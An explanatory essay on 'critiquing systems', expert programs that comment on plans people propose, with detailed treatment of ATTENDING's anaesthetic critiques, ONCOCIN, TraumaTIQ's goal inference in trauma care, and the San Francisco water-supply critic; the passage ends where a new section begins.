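# Critiquing systems: machines that review plans proposed by people

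## What a critiquing system is

A critiquing system, or critic, is a computer program that reviews a solution a person has already worked out. It takes a statement of the problem and the person's proposed solution, and produces a commentary on that solution. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) gives this definition and adds that some critics also suggest repairs. Most early examples came from medicine and engineering. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, a program that critiques a physician's plan for an anaesthetic. JANUS later critiqued kitchen layouts in a similar way. The most familiar critic is the spelling checker.

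The usual advice-giving program of the 1970s and 1980s was an expert system, which produces its own answer instead of reviewing a person's. It holds specialists' knowledge, commonly as a long list of if-then rules. The user enters the facts of a case, and the program chains the rules together until it reaches an answer. With MYCIN, one of the best known, a doctor entered information about a patient with an infection, and the program returned a diagnosis and a choice of antibiotics. Its designers gave it explanations, help commands and automatic spelling correction, but they acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that it never entered routine patient care.

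Suppose a woman who lives in a small town has to be in the capital by ten on Tuesday morning. If she gives an expert system the two places and the deadline, it returns an itinerary: the 6.40 train, one change, arrival at 9.10. If she uses a critic, she also enters her own plan, which is to catch the 7.15, change trains in eleven minutes and arrive at 9.45. The critic returns a comment on that plan, that eleven minutes is tight at that station and that if she misses the connection, the next one arrives at 10.20. She then decides whether to change her plan. She may keep it because she knows that the platforms are side by side or that the meeting never starts on time.

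An expert advisory system falls between an expert system and a critic. Silverman and Wenig distinguish the expert system, which reaches the solution for a user it treats as a novice, from the expert advisory system, which only suggests a solution. The traveller has to compare the suggested itinerary with her own plan herself, whereas a critic examines her plan for her. This difference matters because judging someone else's answer takes work. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for the Canadian defence research agency, points out that users of an expert system must accept or reject a solution they had no part in making and may not fully understand.

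Researchers disagree about what counts as a critiquing system. Silverman and Wenig count spelling checkers as simple critics, though not "expert" ones, since looking words up in a table takes no knowledge of what the text means. (A spelling checker also hardly receives a statement of the problem, because the problem is always the same.) Robbins (1998), in *Design Critiquing Systems*, uses a much narrower definition. He excludes compilers, which translate source code for a machine and print error messages, because they distinguish legal programs from illegal ones but not good legal programs from poor ones. He even excludes "lint", which warns programmers about likely mistakes in legal code, because they must leave their editor to run it. Requiring a critic to run inside the editor makes sense for design software, Robbins's subject, but fits less well when a program sees a doctor's plan only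 after the doctor has finished it. The two-input definition is therefore more useful across fields.

### Two ways to find a fault

A program can arrive at the remark about the eleven minutes in two ways. In differential critiquing, it works out its own solution, compares it with the person's, and comments on the differences. The program computes the 6.40 itinerary, finds that the traveller has chosen the 7.15, and explains what she loses by that choice. In analytical critiquing, the program checks the proposal against rules or expected effects without producing a full solution of its own. For example, a rule might flag any change of trains under fifteen minutes.

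Differential critics work poorly when a problem has several good but very different solutions. Suppose the traveller decides to drive, but the program has planned a rail journey. The program can report that its plan gets her there on time, but comparing the two plans line by line reveals very little. Irandoust, drawing on work by Gerhard Fischer and colleagues on design software, notes that when the two solutions differ fundamentally, such a critic can justify its own but cannot explain what is wrong with the user's. It may also nudge users towards solutions like its own. That could be welcome in a training course, where the program probably has more expertise than the student, but it is harder to justify among professionals.

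An analytical critic avoids this, but it can detect only the problems its rules cover. JANUS checks a kitchen for undesirable spatial relationships between units, but a kitchen can have many other faults. Some designers have combined the methods. Irandoust cites a medical system by Rhein-Desel and Puppe that used a standard diagnostic program for the comparison and a stored library of obvious mistakes for the rule-checking.

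The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) says that a critic is typically harder to build than an ordinary expert system, but also that a critic can be useful with only partial knowledge. The first claim is true of a full differential critic, which needs everything an expert system needs to reach an answer and must also be able to discuss many answers it would not have chosen. The second is true of an analytical critic, which can start work with a handful of rules.

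### When the comment arrives

Critics can also be active, commenting without being asked, or passive, waiting until the user calls them. Separately, critiquing can be batch, which reviews a finished solution, or incremental, which reviews each step as the person takes it.

Whether a critic is active (comments unasked) or passive (waits to be asked) is separate from whether it is incremental (comments on each step) or batch (comments on the finished work). People tend to confuse the two distinctions because a program that comments on every step usually does so unasked. The spelling checkers available to Silverman and Wenig in 1993 were passive and batch, because the writer finished the memo and then ran the check. The red underline that now appears in the middle of a sentence is active and incremental. A booking site that automatically checks the whole itinerary when the traveller presses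 "pay" is active and batch. If she instead presses a "check" button after entering each leg, the critic is passive and incremental.

Early expert critics mostly worked in batch, commenting only after the user had finished a plan, and Silverman and Mezher (1992), in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, blamed this for much of their users' frustration. A traveller who learns late that her connection is too tight may already have booked a hotel and two meetings around it, so repairing one choice means reopening the others. Irandoust also connects timing with method. Analytical critics tend to interfere more because their rules can apply from the first step, whereas critics that work by comparison have to wait until there is something like a whole plan to compare. An analytical critic can still hold its comments until the end.

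### Brittleness, silence and two kinds of omission

Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail, often without warning, on cases its designers did not foresee. If the traveller uses a wheelchair and nobody who wrote the rules thought about lifts, an expert system will print an itinerary with a six-minute change, laid out exactly like a good one. Robbins argues that a person in this position will find it hard to recognise which part of the answer is wrong, because she took no part in the decisions.

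A critic with the same gap in its rules fails differently. If she proposes the six-minute change herself, it prints nothing, and she cannot tell whether the plan is sound or the program missed a fault. But she made the plan herself, using her own knowledge of lifts, and much of the case for critics rests on that. People may become less careful once they know a program will check their work.

The phrase "error of omission" has two meanings. In writing on critics, it usually means something the person left out of the plan. AIDA, a program that checks the identification of antibodies in blood, monitors for errors of omission in this sense, as well as errors of commission, which are wrong things the person did. In research on automation, the phrase means a person's failure to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. A critic is meant to reduce the first kind of error but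 may cause the second, and the two can occur together. For example, the traveller may forget to reserve a wheelchair space and, because the critic has no rule about reservations, take the lack of a warning as approval. The forgotten reservation is an *omitted step*, and her failure to catch it because the program gave no warning is an *omission error under reliance*.

### Critics inside automatic planners

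The word "critic" was used earlier in artificial intelligence for a part of a program that corrects the program's own plan. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) uses the goals of painting a ladder and painting a ceiling to illustrate the difficulty of ordering steps. Anyone who paints the ladder first cannot stand on it to reach the ceiling. A planner that does not know the right order has to discover it.

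HACKER, which Gerald Sussman developed at MIT in the early 1970s, initially assumes that goals are independent and can be achieved in any order. It drafts a plan, simulates carrying it out, classifies each failure as a known type of bug and applies a matching patch, such as inserting a missing step or swapping two goals. Sussman described the method as debugging plans that are almost right. Sacerdoti, in *Automatic Problem Solving*, preferred to call it "bugging", because every problem solver has to debug but HACKER was distinctive in allowing bugs into its plans in the first place.

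Earl Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, tries to avoid putting steps in the wrong order. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) introduced its main idea, a plan whose steps are only partially ordered in time. NOAH leaves open whether to paint the ladder or the ceiling first, and expands each goal into more detailed steps. After each round of expansion, it compiles a table of every fact that more than one step makes true or false. Procedures called critics then search the table. One looks for a step that destroys a condition another step needs. Wet paint would make the ladder unusable, so this critic puts the ceiling first. A second critic deletes duplicate steps, and a third replaces placeholders with actual objects once the choice becomes clear.

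No person proposes anything in either system, and the output is an altered plan without commentary. NOAH did have a human partner in one application, the assembly of equipment, but the roles were the reverse of those in a critiquing system, since the program planned and a human apprentice carried out its instructions. Hagglund draws the same distinction in general terms, between critics as a way of organising a machine's reasoning and critiquing as a way of advising a user who stays in control. A differential critic could use critics like NOAH's internally to work out its own solution, but it becomes a critiquing system when it reviews the person's solution.

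### Which tasks suit a critic

In 1991, Fischer and colleagues made an influential argument, chiefly about design, that critics suit ill-defined problems. These problems have no single best solution, and nobody can state them precisely before trying to solve them. For example, a couple planning a two-week holiday abroad with two children doesn't start with a full list of requirements. They find out that a six-hour drive is unacceptable when they see it in the draft. An expert system needs the specification at the start, and changing it can invalidate the whole answer. A critic can help with only partial knowledge, because it can check whatever draft exists against general knowledge, such as how long small children will sit in a car, without knowing what the ideal holiday would be.

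The same reasoning counts against using a critic when a person can specify the task fully and a program can compute the optimum, as in finding the shortest drive between two addresses. A driver who sketches a route first so that the software can mark its faults wastes a few minutes. Hagglund allows one exception, which is that designers may still prefer a critic because users are more likely to accept it, although this would not make the route any shorter.

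Medicine fits this scheme badly. Herbert Simon and colleagues, whom Irandoust cites, classed medical diagnosis as a well-structured problem because its goals and constraints are clear, even though it takes enormous knowledge. They classed design as ill-structured. Yet diagnosis remains hard to compute despite its clear goals. Rhein-Desel and Puppe thought critiquing was unpromising there, and suspected that critics had made no breakthrough, despite broad acceptance of the idea, because the knowledge required is so complex. Irandoust's explanation is that partial knowledge does not help enough in diagnosis. She also complains, fairly, that the literature had never defined the domains where critics cannot work, and suggests looking at tasks instead of whole fields. A critic can work in a vague domain as long as the task consists largely of satisfying constraints, which a program can check one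 at a time.

One study she describes tested how well a critic could work from partial knowledge in general practice. Kuilboer and colleagues were planning a critic that would see only what family doctors type into their electronic records, and before building it they had human reviewers play its part. Over 87 visits the reviewers asked for missing information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it in 64% of cases. After seeing it, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, changed the other 26% and added 15 new ones. Changes to a quarter of the comments are a lot when the comments concern someone's treatment, and a set of rules would probably be worse than the human reviewers at filling the gaps in a record.

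## ATTENDING: a program that reviewed anaesthetic plans

Perry Miller built ATTENDING, one of the first medical critiquing systems, while he was an assistant professor of anaesthesiology at Yale. He introduced it to anaesthetists in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983) and described its design for computer scientists in *ATTENDING* (1983). In an American teaching hospital, an attending is the senior doctor who hears a trainee's plan for a patient and comments on it, and the program does roughly the same job.

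The user uses menus to enter the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and an anaesthetic plan. The plan covers premedication (drugs given beforehand, often to calm the patient), induction (making the patient unconscious), intubation (putting a breathing tube into the windpipe) and maintenance (keeping the patient unconscious until the surgeon has finished). The program then assembles a discussion of the plan in English prose. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, stress that the physician still selects the final plan. ATTENDING is a passive, batch critic, meaning that it responds only after the doctor has entered a whole plan and asked for comments.

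### Plans as routes through a network

To comment on a plan, a program needs a way to represent the plans the doctor did not choose. A plain list would become unmanageable because the choices multiply. Three ways to induce anaesthesia, four ways to place a breathing tube and five ways to keep the patient unconscious give 60 combinations, without counting premedication or the option of numbing only part of the body.

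Miller used a set of networks instead. Each network consists of points joined by arrows, called arcs, which stand for actions. The top network holds the broad choices, such as general anaesthesia or regional anaesthesia, which numbs one part of the body. The arc for general anaesthesia leads down into another network, with arcs for induction, intubation and maintenance, and each of those leads down again until the arcs stand for individual drugs and techniques. Programs that analyse English sentences already used networks of this kind, in which a route from start to finish corresponds to a grammatical sentence. In ATTENDING, a route corresponds to a complete anaesthetic.

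Rennels and Miller trace one such route. The patient receives thiopental, a fast-acting barbiturate, for induction. The anaesthetist uses succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant, to intubate quickly, and then maintains anaesthesia with nitrous oxide, curare and the inhaled anaesthetic enflurane. To consider a different induction drug, the program only has to swap one arc, so it can stay close to the doctor's plan while looking for something safer.

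### Weighing the risks

Each arc has a list of the risks its technique can pose to different kinds of patient. The program uses these lists to roughly assess the doctor's route and alternatives that might carry fewer risks. Further rules, which Rennels and Miller call contextual preference rules, can then refine the assessment for the particular case.

Miller calls this method heuristic, meaning that it relies on rules of thumb. A formal decision analysis would need a probability and a numerical severity for every complication, and few anaesthetists could supply those for a patient with several illnesses. Rules of thumb are easier to obtain, but someone still has to decide what to do when they conflict. For example, a patient with a full stomach needs a breathing tube quickly, before food or acid can reach the lungs. If the patient also has asthma, the anaesthetist would rather wait until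 the anaesthesia is deep, because touching the airway too early can set off an attack. In his conference paper on ATTENDING, Miller put trade-offs like this at the centre of the method.

Harrison and Johnson's earlier program for the same job, which Rennels and Miller also describe, had about a thousand rules, most of which linked one fact about the patient to one recommendation. A rule might produce "avoid vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure) or "use cricoid pressure" (pressing on the throat to close off the gullet). When two recommendations contradicted each other, the doctor usually had to weigh them, because the designers had written few of the rules that were meant to combine them. ATTENDING did this weighing itself, but still left the choice to the doctor.

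Once the program has chosen which alternatives to discuss, it passes them and the doctor's plan to a module that writes the text. The module assembles words and sentence fragments that fit the patient and the plan. This avoids the need for a fixed message for every combination of patient, plan and alternative, a list that would multiply as possibilities were added. Miller's technique for assembling the text, PROSENET, keeps the organisation of the content separate from its English wording.

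ATTENDING does some analytical and some differential critiquing. Looking up the risks of a proposed drug is analytical, since it needs no rival plan. Searching for a safer route is closer to differential critiquing, but the search starts from the doctor's plan, so the program is less likely to compare two anaesthetics that have nothing in common.

### A patient with asthma

Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with a history of severe asthma who needs an operation. He may also have hypovolaemia, a shortage of circulating blood, and the physician proposes to induce anaesthesia with thiopental.

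The program finds the thiopental arc on the physician's route and checks the drug's risks against the man's problems. Thiopental might bring on bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, because he has asthma, and it might cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure because he is short of blood. The program then searches other ways of inducing anaesthesia and finds ketamine, which addresses both risks because it supports blood pressure and widens the airways.

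The resulting paragraph follows the same order. It lists the two risks of thiopental, one described as "conceivable" and the other as "possible", then introduces ketamine as "an alternative approach" and gives its two advantages. It contains no instruction to change drugs. A physician who has already given the man fluids and is satisfied that his blood volume is normal might reasonably discount the blood pressure risk and consider only the asthma.

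If the physician had proposed ketamine, the program's critique would have been much shorter. An expert system would give the same recommendation in both cases, because it does not take the physician's plan as input.

### Why the doctor goes first

Miller mainly objected that other medical programs, in effect, tried to tell physicians how to practise medicine. He expected doctors to resist this and thought critiquing "may prove more acceptable clinically". This is plausible, and Irandoust cites researchers who went further, suggesting that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays private. Irandoust also notes that a critiquing program can feel like a hindrance, just as a colleague's advice can.

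The history is weak evidence for Miller's expectation, though. MYCIN, which told doctors what to do, never entered routine patient care, but ATTENDING had not entered clinical operation by 1988 either, even though it critiqued doctors' plans instead of giving them instructions. Rennels and Miller's list of unsolved problems suggests other obstacles, which critiquing does not remove. Programs had to connect with real clinical data, fit the demands of the workplace and cope with patients who had several diseases and treatments at once. A critiquing program may even be less convenient, since the doctor has to enter a plan as well as the facts of the case.

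Miller's second reason was that good doctors legitimately differ. Two experienced anaesthetists can give the same patient quite different anaesthetics, and both can be right. An expert system has to recommend one, so it appears to correct every doctor who prefers the other. ATTENDING starts from the anaesthetic the doctor has chosen and points out its risks.

This is probably the strongest of his arguments, but it has limits. Somebody has to write the risk lists and preference rules, and that person's habits can end up in the program as if they were facts about drugs. In 1988 Rennels and Miller still counted variation in practice between experts and between institutions among the major problems for the whole field, so starting from the doctor's plan had not solved the problem. Some variation is also bad practice. If an anaesthetist uses a drug because it was popular when she trained, a program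 that treats her choice as a matter of style does not help her patients. The critic still has to separate acceptable differences from mistakes, which takes much of the medical knowledge an expert system would need.

Responsibility is a less convincing reason to prefer a critic. Miller wrote of potential "medicolegal" advantages, but the doctor makes the decision herself whether she uses ATTENDING or an expert system, since neither can administer drugs. A critic does make it easier for her to answer for that decision. If she drafted the plan, she should be able to explain why she chose each drug, which is harder when she has accepted a finished plan from a machine.

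A critique might also make the anaesthetist's legal position worse. If she reads that thiopental could cause bronchospasm, uses it anyway and the patient has an attack, there may be a written warning that she received and did not follow. An expert system creates a similar problem when a doctor rejects its advice, but a critique identifies the particular risk she took in her own plan. The privacy that might make criticism easier to accept would disappear once the text became part of the patient's record.

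Finally, the doctor has to think about the case before the program comments. This keeps her from starting with the machine's answer and looking for reasons to agree with it. It also lets the program fit its explanation to her reasoning, which is why Rennels and Miller present critiquing as a form of computer explanation. A doctor who has just chosen thiopental can use two sentences on what it might do to this patient, but would get little from a general account of induction drugs.

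But the program can only make her enter a plan, not think it through. A hurried resident could pick the most common choice from each menu, then read the alternatives and copy them. Used this way, ATTENDING works like an expert system but requires more data entry. In 1983 Miller was using it experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents, who had good reason to try a case properly first because the aim was to learn. A consultant with a full operating list might want only the answer.

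### Is a critique also an instruction?

The paragraph about the asthmatic man weakens the contrast between advising on a plan and telling a doctor what to do. It gives two disadvantages of thiopental and two advantages of ketamine, but omits ketamine's disadvantages, which include vivid and sometimes frightening hallucinations as patients wake up. The paragraph so clearly favours ketamine that a junior doctor might treat it as an order, however mild its wording.

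A doctor who rejects an expert system's plan has to produce one of her own, possibly with the patient waiting, whereas a doctor who rejects a critique carries on with the plan she already has. Disagreeing with a critiquing system is therefore easier. This protects her judgement when the program is wrong, but it also makes a correct warning easier to ignore.

A critique is also narrower than a full recommendation. In the example, it challenges only the induction drug, whereas an expert system's answer covers every step, including those on which the doctor didn't want advice. A critique can still in effect tell the doctor what to do, but it usually addresses less of the plan, and it gives reasons.

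### Ventilators, blood pressure and a building tool

Miller and his colleagues then tried the approach in other areas of medicine. HT-ATTENDING reviews drug treatment for essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure with no identifiable cause. PHEO-ATTENDING reviews the tests a doctor orders when looking for a phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that raises blood pressure. Miller also used it to study how a critiquing program should handle disagreement among the experts it draws on. A grant summary on Grantome, a research-funding database, describes plans for a program that would review the diagnosis of fainting. ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program at Stanford, acquired a critiquing version at about the time Miller's group began extending its approach.

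VQ-ATTENDING, which reviews mechanical ventilator settings, made the largest change to the design. ATTENDING looks for risks, whereas VQ-ATTENDING first uses if-then rules to infer the treatment goals for the patient. It discusses those goals and then evaluates the proposed settings by how well they serve them.

Rennels and Miller describe a patient with raised pressure inside the skull and a very low arterial oxygen tension of 40 mm Hg. The ventilator is delivering 60% oxygen. The physician wants to leave that unchanged, raise the breathing rate from 8 to 11 breaths a minute, and increase the PEEP, the pressure that the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath, from 10 to 12 cm of water. Raising the PEEP can improve oxygenation.

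The program infers that the most urgent goal is to get enough oxygen into the blood. Its secondary goals are to avoid lung damage from high concentrations of oxygen and to avoid the dangers of high PEEP. These goals conflict in this patient because more PEEP might help the oxygen level but worsen the pressure in the skull, while pure oxygen can harm the lungs if it continues for long. The critique suggests trying 100% oxygen first, at least until the patient is stable, and checking its effect before raising the PEEP. According to the critique, the physician's increase may still prove necessary eventually.

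This is more useful to a doctor than a bare warning about PEEP, because she can see which goal the program put first and decide whether she agrees. Ventilator Manager, an earlier program in the same field, monitored patients continuously and printed suggestions such as reducing the breathing rate, but it did not weigh the pros and cons of competing options.

Making goals explicit also raises the question of what the program should do when the physician's goals differ from the ones it has inferred. Rennels and Miller suggest that it could critique the goals as well as the settings, but they leave the question for later work. It is central to Van der Lei's *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991), which argues that a doctor reviewing another's treatment has to reconstruct what the other was trying to do before judging whether the treatment makes sense. ATTENDING's menus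 record which drug the anaesthetist chose but not why. The program would write the same paragraph whether she picked thiopental out of habit or because the patient had a very bad experience with ketamine last year.

By the mid-1980s Miller had enough of these programs to attempt a tool for building more. The grant summary describes the broader goal as a "domain-independent" system, meaning it would work for any medical subject. Miller's *Building an Expert Critiquing System* describes the tool, ESSENTIAL-ATTENDING, which he refined while building several critics with it. It covers treatment, the choice of tests and differential diagnosis (deciding which diseases could explain a patient's symptoms). But the paper limits the tool to "a subset of possible critiquing domains" and leaves users to extend it for anything more complex, so the software carried over to new fields less easily than the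 general approach of having a program comment on a person's plan.

Miller had also become more definite about where critics belong. He and Rennels expected them to be particularly useful in fields such as anaesthesia that leave room for variation in practice and for subjective judgement. Fischer's group made a different argument for critics in design, where people discover what they want as they work. An anaesthetist knows from the start that she wants the patient to feel nothing, come to no harm and wake up afterwards, but she can choose among several acceptable ways of achieving this. That helps to explain how a critic could make sense for anaesthetics when other researchers found critiquing unpromising for diagnosis, where two incompatible answers cannot both be right.

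Miller's later programs dealt with differential diagnosis. On this view, that subject makes more sense at an early stage, when a doctor is deciding which diseases to consider and which tests to order, because competent doctors differ about those choices.

### What nobody measured

Nobody measured how often ATTENDING's comments were correct, how often they missed a serious risk, or whether anaesthetists changed their plans after reading them. Nobody compared it with a conventional expert system to test whether doctors found a critic easier to accept, and there was no evidence that patients did better. There was also no published measure of what residents learned when they were taught with it.

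Researchers had at least begun to collect figures on other programs in Rennels and Miller's survey. One team ran the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helps doctors adjust the dose of a heart drug, on the records of 19 patients. It detected all four who had developed toxicity, each time before their physicians did, and raised no false alarms about the other 15. Another team tried a set of computerised ventilator alarms on 157 heart-surgery patients over six months and asked the nurses for their opinion of the 476 alarms that went off. These studies were small, and the digitalis program ignored many complications that real patients have, but the studies show that a modest evaluation was feasible at the time.

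Miller planned to test the hypertension program, HT-ATTENDING, in a controlled experiment at Yale's Primary Care Center and then use it clinically for a period, according to a second summary on Grantome. The summary gives no results for either.

Rennels and Miller say that these programs were research prototypes and that none was in clinical use. They describe the work as exploratory programming, in which a researcher builds part of a solution to learn what the problem is. ATTENDING succeeds by that standard, because it shows that a program can take an anaesthetist's plan, find a safer variant and explain the difference in readable English. However, Miller's reasons for having the doctor propose a plan first are mostly claims about how doctors behave, which building a program cannot test.

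### San Francisco's water operators

Some evidence about acceptance came from outside medicine. *Water-Supply System Operations* (Shepherd and Ortolano, 1996) describes a critiquing program for the San Francisco Water Department. An operator proposes a plan for running the water supply, and the program returns warnings, suggested improvements and alternatives.

The critic extends a conventional expert system, but it refines the operator's plan instead of supplying one. Shepherd and Ortolano report that it attained "a degree of acceptance" in the department, whereas few American water utilities had adopted expert systems. This modestly supports Miller's prediction about professionals who dislike being told what to do, though the evidence comes from one organisation.

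Acceptance by one department does not establish that operators would choose a critic over a conventional expert system. Testing that would require giving them both programs, built from the same knowledge, because otherwise they might just prefer the one with the better rules. Acceptance also does not show that operators made better plans with the critic, caught more of their own mistakes or kept the city better supplied.

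Shepherd and Ortolano say the critic also trains novices and records know-how that experienced operators had never written down. A conventional expert system would record this know-how too, since its designers have to extract the same knowledge. Training is a better argument for the critic, because novices have to attempt a plan before they get help.

People can prefer a critiquing program for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice. An experienced operator may like it because it makes no comment on a familiar plan, and he would like it just as much if the plan contained a fault that the program had no rule to detect.

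## ONCOCIN, TraumaTIQ and HyperCritic: working out a doctor's plan and judging it

ATTENDING could judge each choice in an anaesthetic plan more or less separately because, in Miller's view, decisions in anaesthesia are fairly independent. The way to place a breathing tube has little to do with the drug that puts the patient to sleep. With serious injuries, however, the best treatment for one stab wound depends on what else is wrong with the patient, and the same test can be sensible or wasteful depending on what the surgeon hopes to find.

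In *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal at the University of Pennsylvania, Gertner (1994) describes a trainee surgeon whose patient has an abdominal gunshot wound and is losing blood fast. The trainee plans a CT scan to find the bleeding, then surgery. A senior doctor interrupts to say that a plain X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that the trainee should probably X-ray the chest too, in case the bullet travelled upwards. To make those remarks, the senior doctor has to work out what the trainee wants from the scan, know what she would do herself, and judge that the difference is worth an interruption.

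ONCOCIN prompted the doctor for a plan and compared that plan with its own. TraumaTIQ inferred the doctor's goals from her orders, while HyperCritic ran a set of checks on the medical record.

### ONCOCIN: comparing a plan with the protocol

ONCOCIN advised cancer specialists at Stanford on chemotherapy. Its knowledge came from protocols, written treatment schedules that specify the drugs, the doses and the conditions for changing them. The original version recommended a treatment, and doctors found it irritating to have to justify themselves every time they overrode it. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore adapted the program in 1983 to comment on treatments that doctors proposed.

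As Gertner describes it, the new version still worked out its own treatment first, but withheld it and prompted the doctor to enter hers. It then arranged her plan as a hierarchy of decisions, compared it step by step with its own plan, and listed the differences it classed as significant. If she asked about one, the program answered with an English translation of the rule behind its own choice. It also added the facts that supported the rule to an agenda, a list of things she could ask about next.

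Suppose a protocol prescribes three drugs for a patient with lymphoma and cuts the dose of one by a quarter when the white blood cell count is low. The count is low, but the doctor enters full doses. Her plan and the program's both give chemotherapy this week with the same three drugs, so they differ only in one dose. If she asks about the difference, she reads that the protocol lowers the dose when the count is low, and can then ask why the program classified the count as low. If she had postponed the whole treatment instead, the plans would differ at the top of the hierarchy, and listing every missing dose underneath would add little.

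This is differential critiquing in its purest form, and chemotherapy suits it because the protocol already specifies good treatment, so the program does not have to decide what that is. But the doctor may have kept the dose up for a good reason. For example, the lymphoma may have spread to the bone marrow and be what is keeping the count low, in which case a weaker dose could make matters worse. ONCOCIN could explain how it had reached the lower dose, but Gertner points out that it could not explain what was wrong with the higher one. The doctor would have to work out whether the rule applied to this patient.

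Getting an explanation one question at a time is also slow, which might be acceptable in a clinic before treatment starts but not while a patient is bleeding.

The change to ONCOCIN is better evidence about acceptance than Miller had for ATTENDING, since it began with a complaint from people who were using the program. But it is weak evidence for critiquing in particular, because the doctors objected to justifying their overrides, and the designers could have simply stopped asking for justifications. The complaint also doesn't show whether the critiques were correct. Gertner (1996) remarks in the finished dissertation, *Critiquing*, that very few developers of critics had evaluated their systems' output, and names van der Lei as the notable exception.

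### TraumaTIQ: inferring goals from orders

TraumaTIQ was a critic for emergency teams treating stab and gunshot wounds of the chest and abdomen. It was built on TraumAID, a planning program that the University of Pennsylvania had been developing for almost ten years. TraumAID applies rules to the findings about a patient to produce a list of goals, such as ruling out a kidney injury, and then chooses procedures to meet them. It usually delays expensive tests until the results of cheaper ones justify them. It also chooses a procedure it would normally rank second if that procedure meets two goals at once.

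When expert judges compared TraumAID's plans with the care that 97 patients had actually received, they rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4. Even so, Gertner, like Miller, expected doctors to resist a program that simply displayed its plan. Gertner added that a displayed plan does not help a surgeon who has already departed from it, because she then needs to know whether her departure is dangerous.

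The surgeon also has no time to type, but a nurse already records the findings, treatments and orders in any trauma case on a standard form. TraumAID used an electronic version of this form. Equipment takes time to arrive after the surgeon orders it, which gives TraumaTIQ a chance to comment before anyone acts. Unlike ATTENDING or ONCOCIN, TraumaTIQ revised its critique with each new finding or order.

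The orders show what the surgeon intends to do, but not why. Inferring the purpose behind someone's actions is called plan recognition. It is easier in conversation, where speakers generally want to be understood. TraumaTIQ had to do keyhole recognition, which means inferring a plan only from the actions of a person who makes no effort to reveal it. One established method, by Henry Kautz, picks the explanation that needs the fewest separate goals. Gertner rejected it for trauma because an injured patient often has several unrelated problems, and a surgeon may use a single X-ray to check for all of them.

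Her alternative was to start from what a competent surgeon ought to be doing. In *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, Gertner and Webber (1996) call this giving the physician the "benefit of the doubt". They assumed that a trained physician is probably pursuing a goal that makes sense for the patient, even if the chosen way of achieving it is poor.

For each order, the program first lists every goal that could lead to it, along with the procedure that would connect the two. It then grades the goals by how relevant they are:

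1. Goals that TraumAID is pursuing for this patient now.
2. Goals that could become relevant next. For example, treating a broken rib is potentially relevant while TraumAID is still trying to find out whether a rib is broken.
3. Goals that used to be relevant, but which someone has since dealt with or a test has ruled out.
4. All other goals.

The program keeps only the highest-graded goals. If there are several candidates and all are irrelevant, it records the order as unexplained, since it will criticise the order whatever the reason for it. Otherwise it prefers a procedure whose steps the surgeon has ordered in full, then one she has ordered in part, and then one that appears in TraumAID's own plan. If two explanations tie, the program keeps both.

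Gertner and Webber thought that earlier critiquing systems criticized too much because they considered only actions. A system that also considers the surgeon's goal can accept a different way of reaching it, or present its own suggestion as a better way to reach a goal the surgeon already has. They suggested that excessive criticism might partly explain why no critiquing system appeared on a list of medical programs in routine use at the time. That is possible, but the obstacles that Rennels and Miller described, such as the difficulty of connecting a program to real clinical data, would have kept a less critical system out of hospitals too.

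### One patient, two possible scans

Gertner illustrates the method with a patient who has been shot in the abdomen and has lost feeling in both legs. TraumAID's goal is to determine whether a vertebra in the lower back is broken. Either an X-ray from the side or a CT scan would show this, and TraumAID selects the X-ray because it is quicker.

Whether the surgeon orders the X-ray or the CT scan, TraumaTIQ assumes she is looking for the fracture. It makes no comment if she orders the X-ray, but if she orders the CT scan, it suggests the X-ray instead.

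Now suppose there is also blood in the patient's urine, which may mean an injured kidney. The only test TraumAID has for that is the CT scan. Since the scan would also show the spine, TraumAID drops the X-ray from its plan. A surgeon who orders the CT scan now gets no comment. One who orders only the X-ray gets two comments. The first suggests a CT scan to check the kidney, and the second recommends the scan over the X-ray for the spine because it can check both. The kidney comment appears only if she hasn't ordered the scan within a reasonable time.

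A simple rule against using CT for a suspected spinal fracture would be right for the patient without blood in the urine but wrong for the patient with it. An exception could cover this case, but injuries combine in many ways, and each combination might need its own. The main benefit of differential critiquing is that the critic makes its own plan, so its planner handles these interactions.

### Deciding what to mention

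TraumaTIQ looks for four kinds of discrepancy. The surgeon may have failed to address a goal that TraumAID treats as relevant, ordered something that serves no relevant goal, chosen a less suitable procedure, or done things in the wrong sequence. If she has ordered two procedures, TraumaTIQ gives her some leeway by assuming that she knows which should come first.

Omissions are hard for a program to judge during treatment, because a surgeon who has not ordered a test may be about to. Gertner's proposed rule of thumb was to wait for about a tenth of the time a problem could safely be left, so the program would comment after five minutes on a problem that could wait 50. The finished version mentions catastrophic problems immediately and waits longer to mention the rest.

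Many discrepancies are not worth mentioning. Giving antibiotics without a clear reason does little harm, but an unnecessary peritoneal lavage, in which doctors wash fluid through the abdomen to look for blood, is invasive and takes time. Gertner proposed that the program ignore errors that are probably harmless, produce a reminder for those that might do harm, and produce a warning for those that might kill the patient. She considered features such as the urgency, cost and risk of each action, and whether it was meant to diagnose or to treat.

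Someone still has to decide how serious each error is. Gertner turned to the judges who had reviewed the 97 cases and found that they rarely agreed about individual errors. She found more consistent patterns when she looked at broader features. Judges tended, for example, to mark the omission of standard tests as serious even when the patient's injury did not require them. Such patterns are a reasonable basis for a filter, but they reflect what surgeons disapprove of, which may differ from what harms patients.

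Rankin's CRIME, a critic for the treatment of urinary infections, could confirm a correct decision as well as warn about a risky one. A later version recorded what the user appeared to believe and left out anything she already knew. Gertner decided against having TraumaTIQ confirm every sound order, reasoning that this is neither appropriate nor necessary in a crisis. A surgeon using TraumaTIQ therefore had to work out for herself what it meant when the system made no comment.

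### A stab wound, order by order

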